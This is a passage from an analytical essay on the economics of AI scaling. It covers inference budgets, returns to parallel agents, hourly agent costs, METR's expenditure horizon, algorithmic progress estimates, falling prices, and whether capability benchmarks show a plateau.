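McFadyen and colleagues also asked how best to divide a fixed number of tokens. They compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them found the answer.

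| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where one attempt takes few tokens. On the others, each attempt needs more tokens to complete the task. The large gains are the hardest to obtain in practice, because a user with ten answers to a medical question does not have the benchmark's scoring key to identify the correct one. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and three of them did slightly worse with it on FrontierMath.

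### Agents that work together

Parallel agents can also share a task and exchange messages. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents working together for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Naam argues that the number of agents doesn't show how much each additional agent contributed. In his reading of the experiments, larger teams finish sooner but can solve only slightly harder problems than smaller teams can. He describes the returns as logarithmic or worse, possibly with a ceiling, and acknowledges that there is less data than he would like.

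A small difference in the exponent greatly changes how many agents it takes to double output. If output grows as the square root of the number of agents, doubling it takes four times as many. If it grows as the 0.2 power, doubling takes 32 times as many, and at the 0.1 power, 1,024 times as many. Naam contrasts such figures with a 2026 model of AI research by Alan Chan and colleagues, which assumes that doubling the research workforce speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.6.

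The closest test of Naam's claim is one Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5.5. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so going from 10 agents to 100 mostly added speed.

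OpenAI's result is weaker evidence for large teams of agents than it first appears. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at the company, said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but that OpenAI had skipped the comparison because of its cost. He gave most of the credit to the underlying model and less than 10% to using many agents.

Ord has estimated how much more agent time it takes to finish a task sooner by running agents in parallel. He assumes that n agents work n^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 for a perfectly divisible task. For teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, he estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for human teams. At those values, 100 agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one but use four to ten times as many agent-hours.

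Other experiments compare teams of agents with a single agent on the same budget. Researchers at Google and MIT ran 180 such comparisons, which the news site The Decoder describes in *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*. Teams did up to 81% better on financial analysis, where agents could study sales, costs and market data separately. They did 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in Minecraft, because each action changed what the next agent had to work with. Teams rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

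Stanford researchers found that, on two tests of multi-step reasoning, a single agent almost always matched or beat a team of agents with the same compute, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*. The main exception came when the researchers corrupted the input text, because dividing the work then helped the agents filter out errors.

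These two studies support Naam's general point, but they do not measure what happens when a team's total budget grows with its size. They also tested agents in team structures that the researchers had set in advance. OpenAI now trains some models to communicate and organize their own work, which might improve the returns. A September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and Berkeley, also described by Understanding AI, offers some evidence for this. Teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time and resources, and only a team finished one of the tasks. With so few examples, it is unclear how often teams have this advantage.

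### Ord's hourly cost

Steeply diminishing returns matter less if the AI remains much cheaper than a person. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord compares the cost of an agent with the length of the tasks it can do. He divides the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. The result is a cost per hour of human work, however long the AI takes. If a model with a two-hour horizon needs $20 for such a task, its rate is $10 an hour.

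Ord used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, because METR does not publish a simple cost for each time horizon. METR runs models until their performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond, so its total spending is a poor guide to what the performance required. The chart plots the time horizon each model reaches against the money spent on tokens, on logarithmic axes. A nearly straight line shows human software engineers, whose cost rises in proportion to task length.

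His method has three steps:

1. Draw lines of constant hourly cost. On this chart they are diagonals with a slope of one, because doubling both the cost and the horizon leaves the rate unchanged. Lines further to the left represent lower rates.
2. Find the diagonal that just touches a model's curve. The point of contact is the "sweet spot", where the model is cheapest per hour. To the left of it, the horizon grows faster than the cost, and to the right it grows more slowly.
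3. Find where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At this "saturation point", a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

The sweet spot is where the average return peaks. Ord describes it as the point where diminishing marginal returns begin, but on an S-shaped curve the return to each additional dollar starts to fall somewhat earlier. This difference does not affect the hourly rates, which depend only on the average return.

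| | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour at its sweet spot | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | about $120 | – |

The figures for GPT-5 show how expensive the last part of a curve can be. A 45-minute task at $13 an hour costs about $10, while a two-hour task at $120 an hour costs $240, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. The agent also fails half the time at the 50% horizon, so it would be poor value even at a human's hourly rate.

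On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would show what is technically possible, and what is affordable would lag increasingly far behind it.

Ord was cautious about the numbers. METR appears to have estimated the prices of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. Some curves also jump at the end because the model gave its answer only at the last moment, so a stretch that looks flat could hide progress. Setting the saturation point at one tenth is partly arbitrary. The sample was small, and Ord did not calculate a trend line or plot the rates against release dates, which would have tested his claim about time more directly.

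Dividing a spending limit by a horizon can also overstate the rate. METR estimates a horizon from results on tasks of many lengths, so successes on long tasks can raise it. For example, an agent might spend exactly $1 for each hour of human work it replaces, and successes on some eight-hour tasks might bring its estimated horizon to two hours. Those tasks require a spending limit of at least $8. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 an hour, four times the agent's actual rate.

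### When a larger bill means a longer task

Ryan Greenblatt addresses the same question by distinguishing larger tasks from inference scaling. For each task, he compares the cost of using the AI with the cost of using a human. The figures below are invented, except for the engineer's rate of $120 an hour, which comes from Ord.

| Task | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
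| One hour of human work | $120 | $6 | 5% |
| Eight hours of human work | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| One hour of human work, with eight times the inference | $120 | $48 | 40% |

Going from the first row to the second raises the AI's total cost eightfold, but its relative cost stays at 5%, so price doesn't prevent developers from repeating this step with still longer tasks. Going from the first row to the third also raises the total cost eightfold, but this increase does bring AI closer to being uneconomic. Another one like it would raise the cost to $384, more than three times the human's price.

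Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length up to some length, which depends on how capable the model is. Beyond that, extra spending buys much less. With a better model, cost stays proportional up to a longer task length, so the model can do longer tasks at about the same relative cost. He thinks spending more relative to human cost probably played a large part in some results, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

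Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking exercises, AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed against the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person eight times as long would then need about four to eight times the tokens. At a constant price per token, the AI's cost relative to the person's would stay the same or fall as tasks get longer.

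This supports Greenblatt, but not conclusively. The data include only the cheapest successful attempt at each task, so they leave out failures and tasks that no agent could solve. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These rise much faster than the fitted power law predicts. If they were accurate, relative cost would increase with task length.

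Ord replied to Greenblatt that in the early part of METR's curves, the horizon grows faster than in proportion to spending, perhaps as the fifth power for some models. He agreed that this strengthened the case for treating that part separately, but noted that newer models were not always cheaper. OpenAI's curves cross, and on a similar METR chart o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets. Even a model that is cheaper than its predecessor at every task length can have a more expensive sweet spot, because the sweet spot may be at a longer task. Ord thought there probably was a harmless and a worrying kind of inference scaling, but doubted that Greenblatt had drawn the line between them in quite the right place.

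Greenblatt replied that METR's curves show what a model has achieved when its run is cut off partway through, not the best performance available at each budget. An agent with a large budget may leave an essential step until late, as GPT-5 apparently did, and so look incapable at lower budgets. The same agent might have finished for less if it had been given the lower limit at the start. Ord accepted this point. It weakens his estimates of hourly cost, but it also casts doubt on the steep early part of the curves, since an agent that gives its answers late will seem to improve suddenly when it does.

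### METR's expenditure horizon

A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same budget and measure what each achieves. In July, METR (2026) proposed such a measure, the expenditure horizon, for problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. It is the budget at which an agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the human does better on larger ones. The agent's costs include its tokens and the chips it uses for experiments.

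METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, participants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

For the human side of the comparison, METR relied partly on guesswork. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements, which together saved 9.8%. METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every recent improvement from the submitted code, then raised the estimates by 58% because they were too low where METR could check them. Both methods gave estimates of roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement. METR valued the time at $150 an hour and rounded the result to $2,500 for each 1%.

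Six models then worked alone, starting from a version of the program that took about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 the highest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the program by only about 1% and 1.5% respectively, whereas $10,000 of human labour would buy about 4% at METR's estimated rate.

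The newer models kept improving roughly in line with the logarithm of spending, up to thousands of dollars, while the older ones stopped early. Inference was a small part of the cost, however, because experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of it in most runs. METR thinks a better setup could considerably reduce the cost of experiments but would probably not increase the largest speedup the agents achieved.

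The result depends heavily on the assumed price of human progress:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR believes it probably underestimated the human cost, because its figure leaves out earlier research and much of the time contributors spent discussing ideas. It also leaves out their computing costs, which the two contributors put at $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their work. Including all these costs would make the agents look better compared with the humans.

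But some of the agents' improvements were of little use. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. He admired GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but said most of the changes were adjustments to settings that would not help much with other models. He would have rejected a few because they were fitted too closely to the contest's exact target.

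Even when an agent beats a human with $1,000, running it again does not produce the same gain twice. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run uses up most of them, whereas people can look for other kinds. The test covered only agents working alone, so it does not show how much they could save a researcher who used them selectively.

METR's measurement also predates several stronger models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. If a future agent outperformed humans at every budget, the human and agent performance curves would never cross, so the agent would have no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

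## How better algorithms and cheaper hardware change the cost

A curve of capability against compute describes one set of methods at one date. Developers move along the curve when they buy more compute. If they find a better training method or cleaner data, they get a new curve, on which each score takes less compute. Cheaper chips lower the price of each FLOP without changing the curve.

The argument's third premise is that these savings, though real, don't change the shape of the curve, so the next gain still takes the same multiple of compute.

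### Effective compute

If better methods let a developer reach the same result with A times less compute, then C FLOP do the work that A × C FLOP did before. Researchers call this product effective compute. On a logarithmic curve, the score is then

S = a + b log(A × C) = a + b log A + b log C

Doubling A therefore adds exactly as much to the score as doubling C.

Gains from compute and algorithms multiply, so their shares of the total are calculated with logarithms. Ord's figures of fourfold yearly growth in compute and threefold improvement in algorithms give a combined twelvefold gain. Algorithms account for log 3 / log 12, or 44%, of that gain, and compute accounts for the other 56%.

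Cheaper hardware offsets part of the cost of growing compute fourfold a year. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), Moore's law would bring a 32-fold improvement over ten years, which is about 1.4-fold a year. If the price of compute fell at that rate, spending would have to grow only 2.8-fold a year.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of logarithmic growth |
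|---|---|---|
| Higher spending | 2.8 | 42% |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 14% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 44% |
| Effective compute | 12 | 100% |

### A saving that grows every year

In the formula above, a gain of g points takes 10^(g/b) times the compute, whatever the value of A. Ord is therefore right that a single improvement of this kind changes only a constant. But algorithms keep improving. If A triples every year, the physical compute needed for a score S after t years is

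C = 10^((S − a)/b) / 3^t

The compute needed with fixed algorithms grows exponentially with the score, but better algorithms reduce that requirement exponentially over time. At this rate, a developer who waits 2.1 years can take the next tenfold step with no more compute than the last one took. A step of about 70-fold, the size of those between GPT models, takes just under four years, or about 1.7 years if compute also grows fourfold a year.

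If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls exponentially over time, that decline can offset the exponential growth in compute that further gains require, for as long as the decline continues. Steady gains therefore need not require exponentially more physical compute, even if gains do require exponentially more compute with the methods available at any one date.

The reply depends on algorithms continuing to improve, which the curve does not guarantee. The savings from better algorithms may also depend on the compute spending they are supposed to replace. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, for example, finding better algorithms requires experiments that use compute.

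### Whether algorithms have changed the slope

The formula assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes another possibility, in which a new method makes performance improve faster as compute grows, so its advantage is small for small models and large for big ones.

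Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used small language models to test whether better algorithms shift the curve of performance against compute sideways or make it steeper. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it. A sideways shift gives the same gain at every scale, while a steeper curve gives a gain that grows with compute.

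The researchers compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. The researchers then compared a modern transformer with one without several improvements made since 2017. These two had almost the same slope, so the later improvements only shifted the curve, while the switch to transformers made it steeper.

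This contradicts the third premise, at least for the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The modern transformer's reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.093, and the two measured gains imply an exponent of about 0.07 for the LSTM. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and more than 20,000 times with an LSTM. The 2022 fit gave a lower multiple, about 90, but used different text and split it into tokens differently. The transformer reduced the multiple, although returns still diminished steeply. Ord leaves room for such changes, suggesting in his discussion with Tremlett that exponential growth in inputs may be hiding "fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms".

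A steeper curve also makes algorithms and compute hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP and added estimates for other improvements. They arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, sized by the 2020 scaling rule | 352 times |
| From the 2020 scaling rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7 times |
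| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |

The first two gains depend on scale, and they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year for a developer whose budget kept pace with the frontier. Part of the 44% share for algorithms in Ord's figures may therefore have appeared only because compute was growing.

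The measured rate also depends on the older method used as the baseline. Suppose a developer invents nothing new but trains ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design always halves the compute an ordinary transformer needs. The developer's algorithmic gain over an LSTM then grows by 63% a year, because transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

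These results rely on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI pointed out that the LSTM experiments in an earlier version of the paper stopped below 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They did not test different training data or any improvement made after 2023.

Better training data may matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared the effect of changes in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 with the effect of changes in open training data. The older data set had about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newer one contains text from across the web that a trained classifier selected as useful. In their small-scale test, better data contributed more than better model design. Epoch AI adds that capabilities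 improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by a design that helps only at larger scale.

### Estimates of the rate

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are based on already released models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used about 230 of them, a little over half of which were not transformers, and found a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. The method assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill later argued that this assumption could bias the result considerably, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

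Ho and colleagues used their comparison of Llama families to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. They modeled capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the slope and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The slope averaged 0.168 across the three families. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

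The answer depends heavily on the slope. Two of the families imply a yearly factor of four or five, but Llama 3.1, with a shallower slope, implies 20. When the slope is shallower, extra compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. The full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assumed that the slope stays constant over time and did not have enough data to test this, so their result cannot settle the dispute over the third premise.

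The strongest case for compute comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which uses MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. A regression splits each model's log-odds of a correct answer into parts attributed to its compute, its release period and its developer, plus a remainder. The release-period part captures progress shared across the field, and the developer part is the "secret sauce" of the title.

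Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Compute accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model of the last. Compute at the frontier of the data set grew about 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues calculate that this growth alone could explain all of the improvement in the top score.

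Starting from Llama 2 70B probably exaggerates the role of compute, because OpenAI released GPT-4 during the first period and Llama 2 70B was therefore not the frontier model at the time. If compute had grown fivefold a year, Epoch AI's figure for the largest training runs, it would have increased only about 50-fold over the whole period. Compute would then account for about two thirds of the growth in effective compute, compared with about four fifths if compute grew 5,000-fold.

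The end point also affects the result, because GPT-4.5 used an unusual amount of compute even for OpenAI, and the data end before the more efficient GPT-5. On the MATH Level 5 benchmark, compute's share fell slightly instead, from 75% to 73%.

The next table shows how each estimate would change the accounting if compute grew fourfold a year, as in Ord's figures.

| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed result | Share due to algorithms |
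|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 35% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 230 released models | 2.8 times | 43% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 released models | about 3.5 times | 47% |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scores and Llama families | 6 times (1 to 50) | 56% (0% to 74%) |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 62% (33% to 74%) |

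Ord's 44% is well within this range, but the range is too wide to show whether compute or algorithms contributed more.

### Catching up with an older model

Algorithms matter much more to developers who want to match an existing model than to those trying to build the best one. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, fell 50-fold. Some developers of small models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within one company, the most efficient models could be more than 40 times as efficient as the least.

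Some of these savings require an existing larger model. In distillation, developers train a small model on a larger one's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer trying to build the first model at a new level of capability has no model at that level to distill.

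Catch-up rates also look faster when the first model to reach a level was inefficient. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the post's high estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less.

### The price of a fixed score and the price of the best score

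The same contrast appears in what users pay. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the price of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by archived token prices from April 2024 onwards. They then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

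The price fell by a factor of five to ten each year on tests of science and mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group but only 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. The coding results came from just 19 models and were consistent with no fall. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the price still fell threefold a year.

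Yet the cost of running the benchmarks, regardless of score, stayed flat or rose. Newer models were often larger and wrote more text before answering. Some cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

Higher scores can cost exponentially more than lower ones even while the price of any given score falls over time. Suppose that scoring ten points higher always costs ten times as much, and that the price of every score falls to a fifth of its previous level each year.

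| Score | Price in year 0 | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| 60 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 |
| 70 | $100 | $20 | $4 |

If the best available score rises from 50 to 60 to 70 over two years, users who always want the best pay $1, then $2, then $4, even though the price of each score falls by 80% a year. Their cost doubles each year because the ten-point gain multiplies the price by ten, while the yearly fall in price divides it by only five. The price of the best score rises whenever the first number is larger than the second. If the best score rose by only five points a year, the first number would be about 3.2 and the price of the best score would fall.

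The claim that each further gain costs exponentially more is about prices within a single year, when a score of 60 points costs ten times as much as a score of 50. It can still be true if the price of 50 points falls over time. The amount developers must spend to sustain progress depends on how the price of the best score changes over time, so that trend is more relevant. Even that trend can mislead, because the cost may rise when the tasks get longer, as Greenblatt argues.

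Falling prices matter more for Ord's worry that inference will be a lasting burden. Epoch AI objected that his study of hourly costs included only models that were state of the art when they came out, and so didn't capture how quickly later models become cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million for the same score. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost roughly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but that is still equivalent to a fivefold fall per year.

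At the faster end of Epoch's range, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch warns that the decline may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so prices measured on benchmarks may fall faster than the price of useful results.

### Price per token and price per task

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined about 21,000 posted prices with capability estimates based on benchmark scores and found much slower price declines across the wider market. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of existing models fell by about 7% a year. At constant capability, it fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The constant-capability decline came entirely from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and all of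 it occurred in 2025.

A 40% fall is only a 1.7-fold drop. Zhu tracked prices across the whole market, while *The Price of Progress* tracked the cheapest ways to reach each score, which explains part of the difference between their results. But even the lowest price per token for models above a fixed capability threshold fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data, depending on the threshold.

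The index is also sensitive to the capability scale. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, the yearly fall under one method shrank from 53% to 30%, though the ranking of the models barely changed. As with the ECI, the choice of tests can change the distances between models without changing their order.

Price per token can also fall while the price of a completed task stays the same. If tokens become 40% cheaper but a model uses 1.7 times as many per task, the user saves nothing. Zhu found no clear decline in price per completed task at constant capability, though the data could not rule one out. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month.

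By contrast, Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of completing a task at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI gave the same rate in September 2026. Zhu's data cannot be used to test this estimate because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study.

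## What a plateau is, and whether the record shows one

Each year, users can pay less for a result that AI has already achieved, while developers pay more for each new one. Some people conclude from the rising cost that AI has reached a plateau, but they use "plateau" to mean at least five different things.

| Meaning | What happens | What capability does over time |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each further unit of compute adds less than the one before | Can keep rising at a steady rate |
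| Slowdown | Each year's gain is smaller than the last | Rises more slowly |
| Ceiling effect | Scores approach the maximum of a test | The test cannot show |
| Halt in inputs | Developers stop adding compute and research effort | Stops, and can resume if they add more |
| Flatline | Compute and research effort keep growing without result | Stops |

Only a flatline matches the stronger conclusion some people draw from the four premises. Diminishing returns do not imply a flatline, or even a slowdown.

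### From returns on compute to progress over time

Suppose that the score follows S = a + b log C, and that compute starts at C0 and multiplies by g every year. After t years, C = C0 × g^t, so

S = a + b log C0 + (b log g) × t

The first two terms are constant, so the score rises by b log g points every year. The score therefore rises in a straight line over time, even though returns to compute diminish steeply.

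Now suppose that developers add the same amount of compute, r, every year, so that C = C0 + rt. With logarithms to base 10, the score rises at a rate of

(b / 2.3) × r / C

points a year. As C grows, this rate shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The table uses b = 15 points, as in the first invented example, and starts with one unit of compute.

| | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute grows by four units a year | Compute stays constant |
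|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in year 1 | 10.5 points | 10.5 points | 0 |
| Gain in year 2 | 10.5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Gain in year 3 | 10.5 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Gain in year 10 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Total after ten years | 105 | 24 | 0 |

In the middle column, the first 10.5 points take one year, the next 10.5 take five years and the 10.5 after that take 25. The score would eventually show almost no change from year to year, although it has no upper limit. Better algorithms would add to the gain in every column.

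The score can stop rising while compute keeps multiplying only if b falls to zero. The logarithmic formula would then no longer hold, for example because the true curve has a ceiling.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, makes the same distinction. He considers AI progress linear rather than exponential, because it is logarithmic in resources that grow exponentially. Returns diminish strongly, but progress over time slows only as much as the growth in resources slows. Nesov suggests that people keep thinking they see a plateau because they expected exponential improvement, which in his view never took place, and because frequent small releases make it hard to notice how much models have improved over two and a half years. If progress became three times slower, the same improvement would take about eight years.

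### When a gain costs too much to buy

There is a good argument for using "plateau" more broadly, to include cases where progress stops because nobody will pay for it. A company waiting for a better model does not care why it fails to arrive. If the next improvement costs ten times as much as the last and nobody will fund it, frontier models stop improving, just as they would if no amount of money could help.

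The writer Scott Alexander describes a precedent from aviation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each improving until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop the next kind of engine. Most people would call that a plateau, even if a faster aircraft is physically possible.

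The Stanford AI100 panel comes close to this view of AI. According to Constantin, its November 2026 report says that compute for frontier models costs too much. Ord's hourly cost estimates raised a similar worry, that affordable capability might fall further and further behind what is technically possible.

But a halt caused by cost would end when prices fell or budgets rose, whereas in a flatline neither cheaper compute nor a larger budget would help. According to the studies in the previous section, the price of a fixed benchmark score falls severalfold a year, so a result that is too expensive today may be affordable in two years. It is clearer to call the first case a halt in inputs caused by cost.

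### Four cases that look like plateaus

The March 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI gives a score of 126.2, led the ECI for 50 weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher, far less than the uncertainty in either score. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described GPT-4's time at the top of the index as a record run.

The best score stayed flat for a year because GPT-4 had been well ahead of its competitors, and they needed that long to catch up. They were improving quickly in the meantime. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, and less than eight months later Claude 3 Opus scored seven points higher and replaced GPT-4 at the top. The best score rose by about another 16 points over the next ten months. Because the best score rises in steps, a year without a record is weak evidence that progress has stopped. Since September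 2024, no record on Epoch's list has lasted longer than about three and a half months.

The second case is the "wall" of late 2024. That November, several news organizations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller improvements than they had expected from larger pre-training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

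The reports described a real problem. On the ECI, the best models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. But this slow progress continued after the reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 in October 2024, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 the following February. Pre-training has also improved since then, at least at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how the perplexity of its base models had improved over time.

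OpenAI had released an early version of o1 by the time of the wall reports. The full model followed in December and scored 142.7, more than eight points above the best score of any non-reasoning model two months earlier. The frontier therefore kept advancing through a different method after one had slowed down.

A single model's cost curve can also flatten while the frontier rises, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated cyberattack. The frontier is the best result from any model, so it flattens only if new models stop having higher limits than old ones.

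The last case is a benchmark that models have almost completed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems, which means Astra solved all but one. A later model could improve on that score by only two points. The ECI still had room to rise, and its best score increased by five points within about two months of Astra's record.

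### The ECI from 2023 to November 2026

The table gives the best ECI score at the end of each year and the latest record. Scores up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's list, and the latest comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the institute's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date | Best model | ECI | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – |
| End of 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
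| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | about 19 |

The gain in 2025 was smaller than in 2024, but this may not indicate a slowdown, because the 2024 figure includes a one-off jump when the first reasoning models appeared. The 2026 gain is less certain, because the last two rows come from different editions of the index. Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra, for example, was 166 in September and 169 in November. A new statistical method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, so it probably does not explain the whole difference. Even if Fable 5.2's score were three points lower, the 2026 gain would be about 16 points in a little over ten months, still faster than 14 points a year.

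Bogaart and colleagues say Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but warn that it is only one data point.

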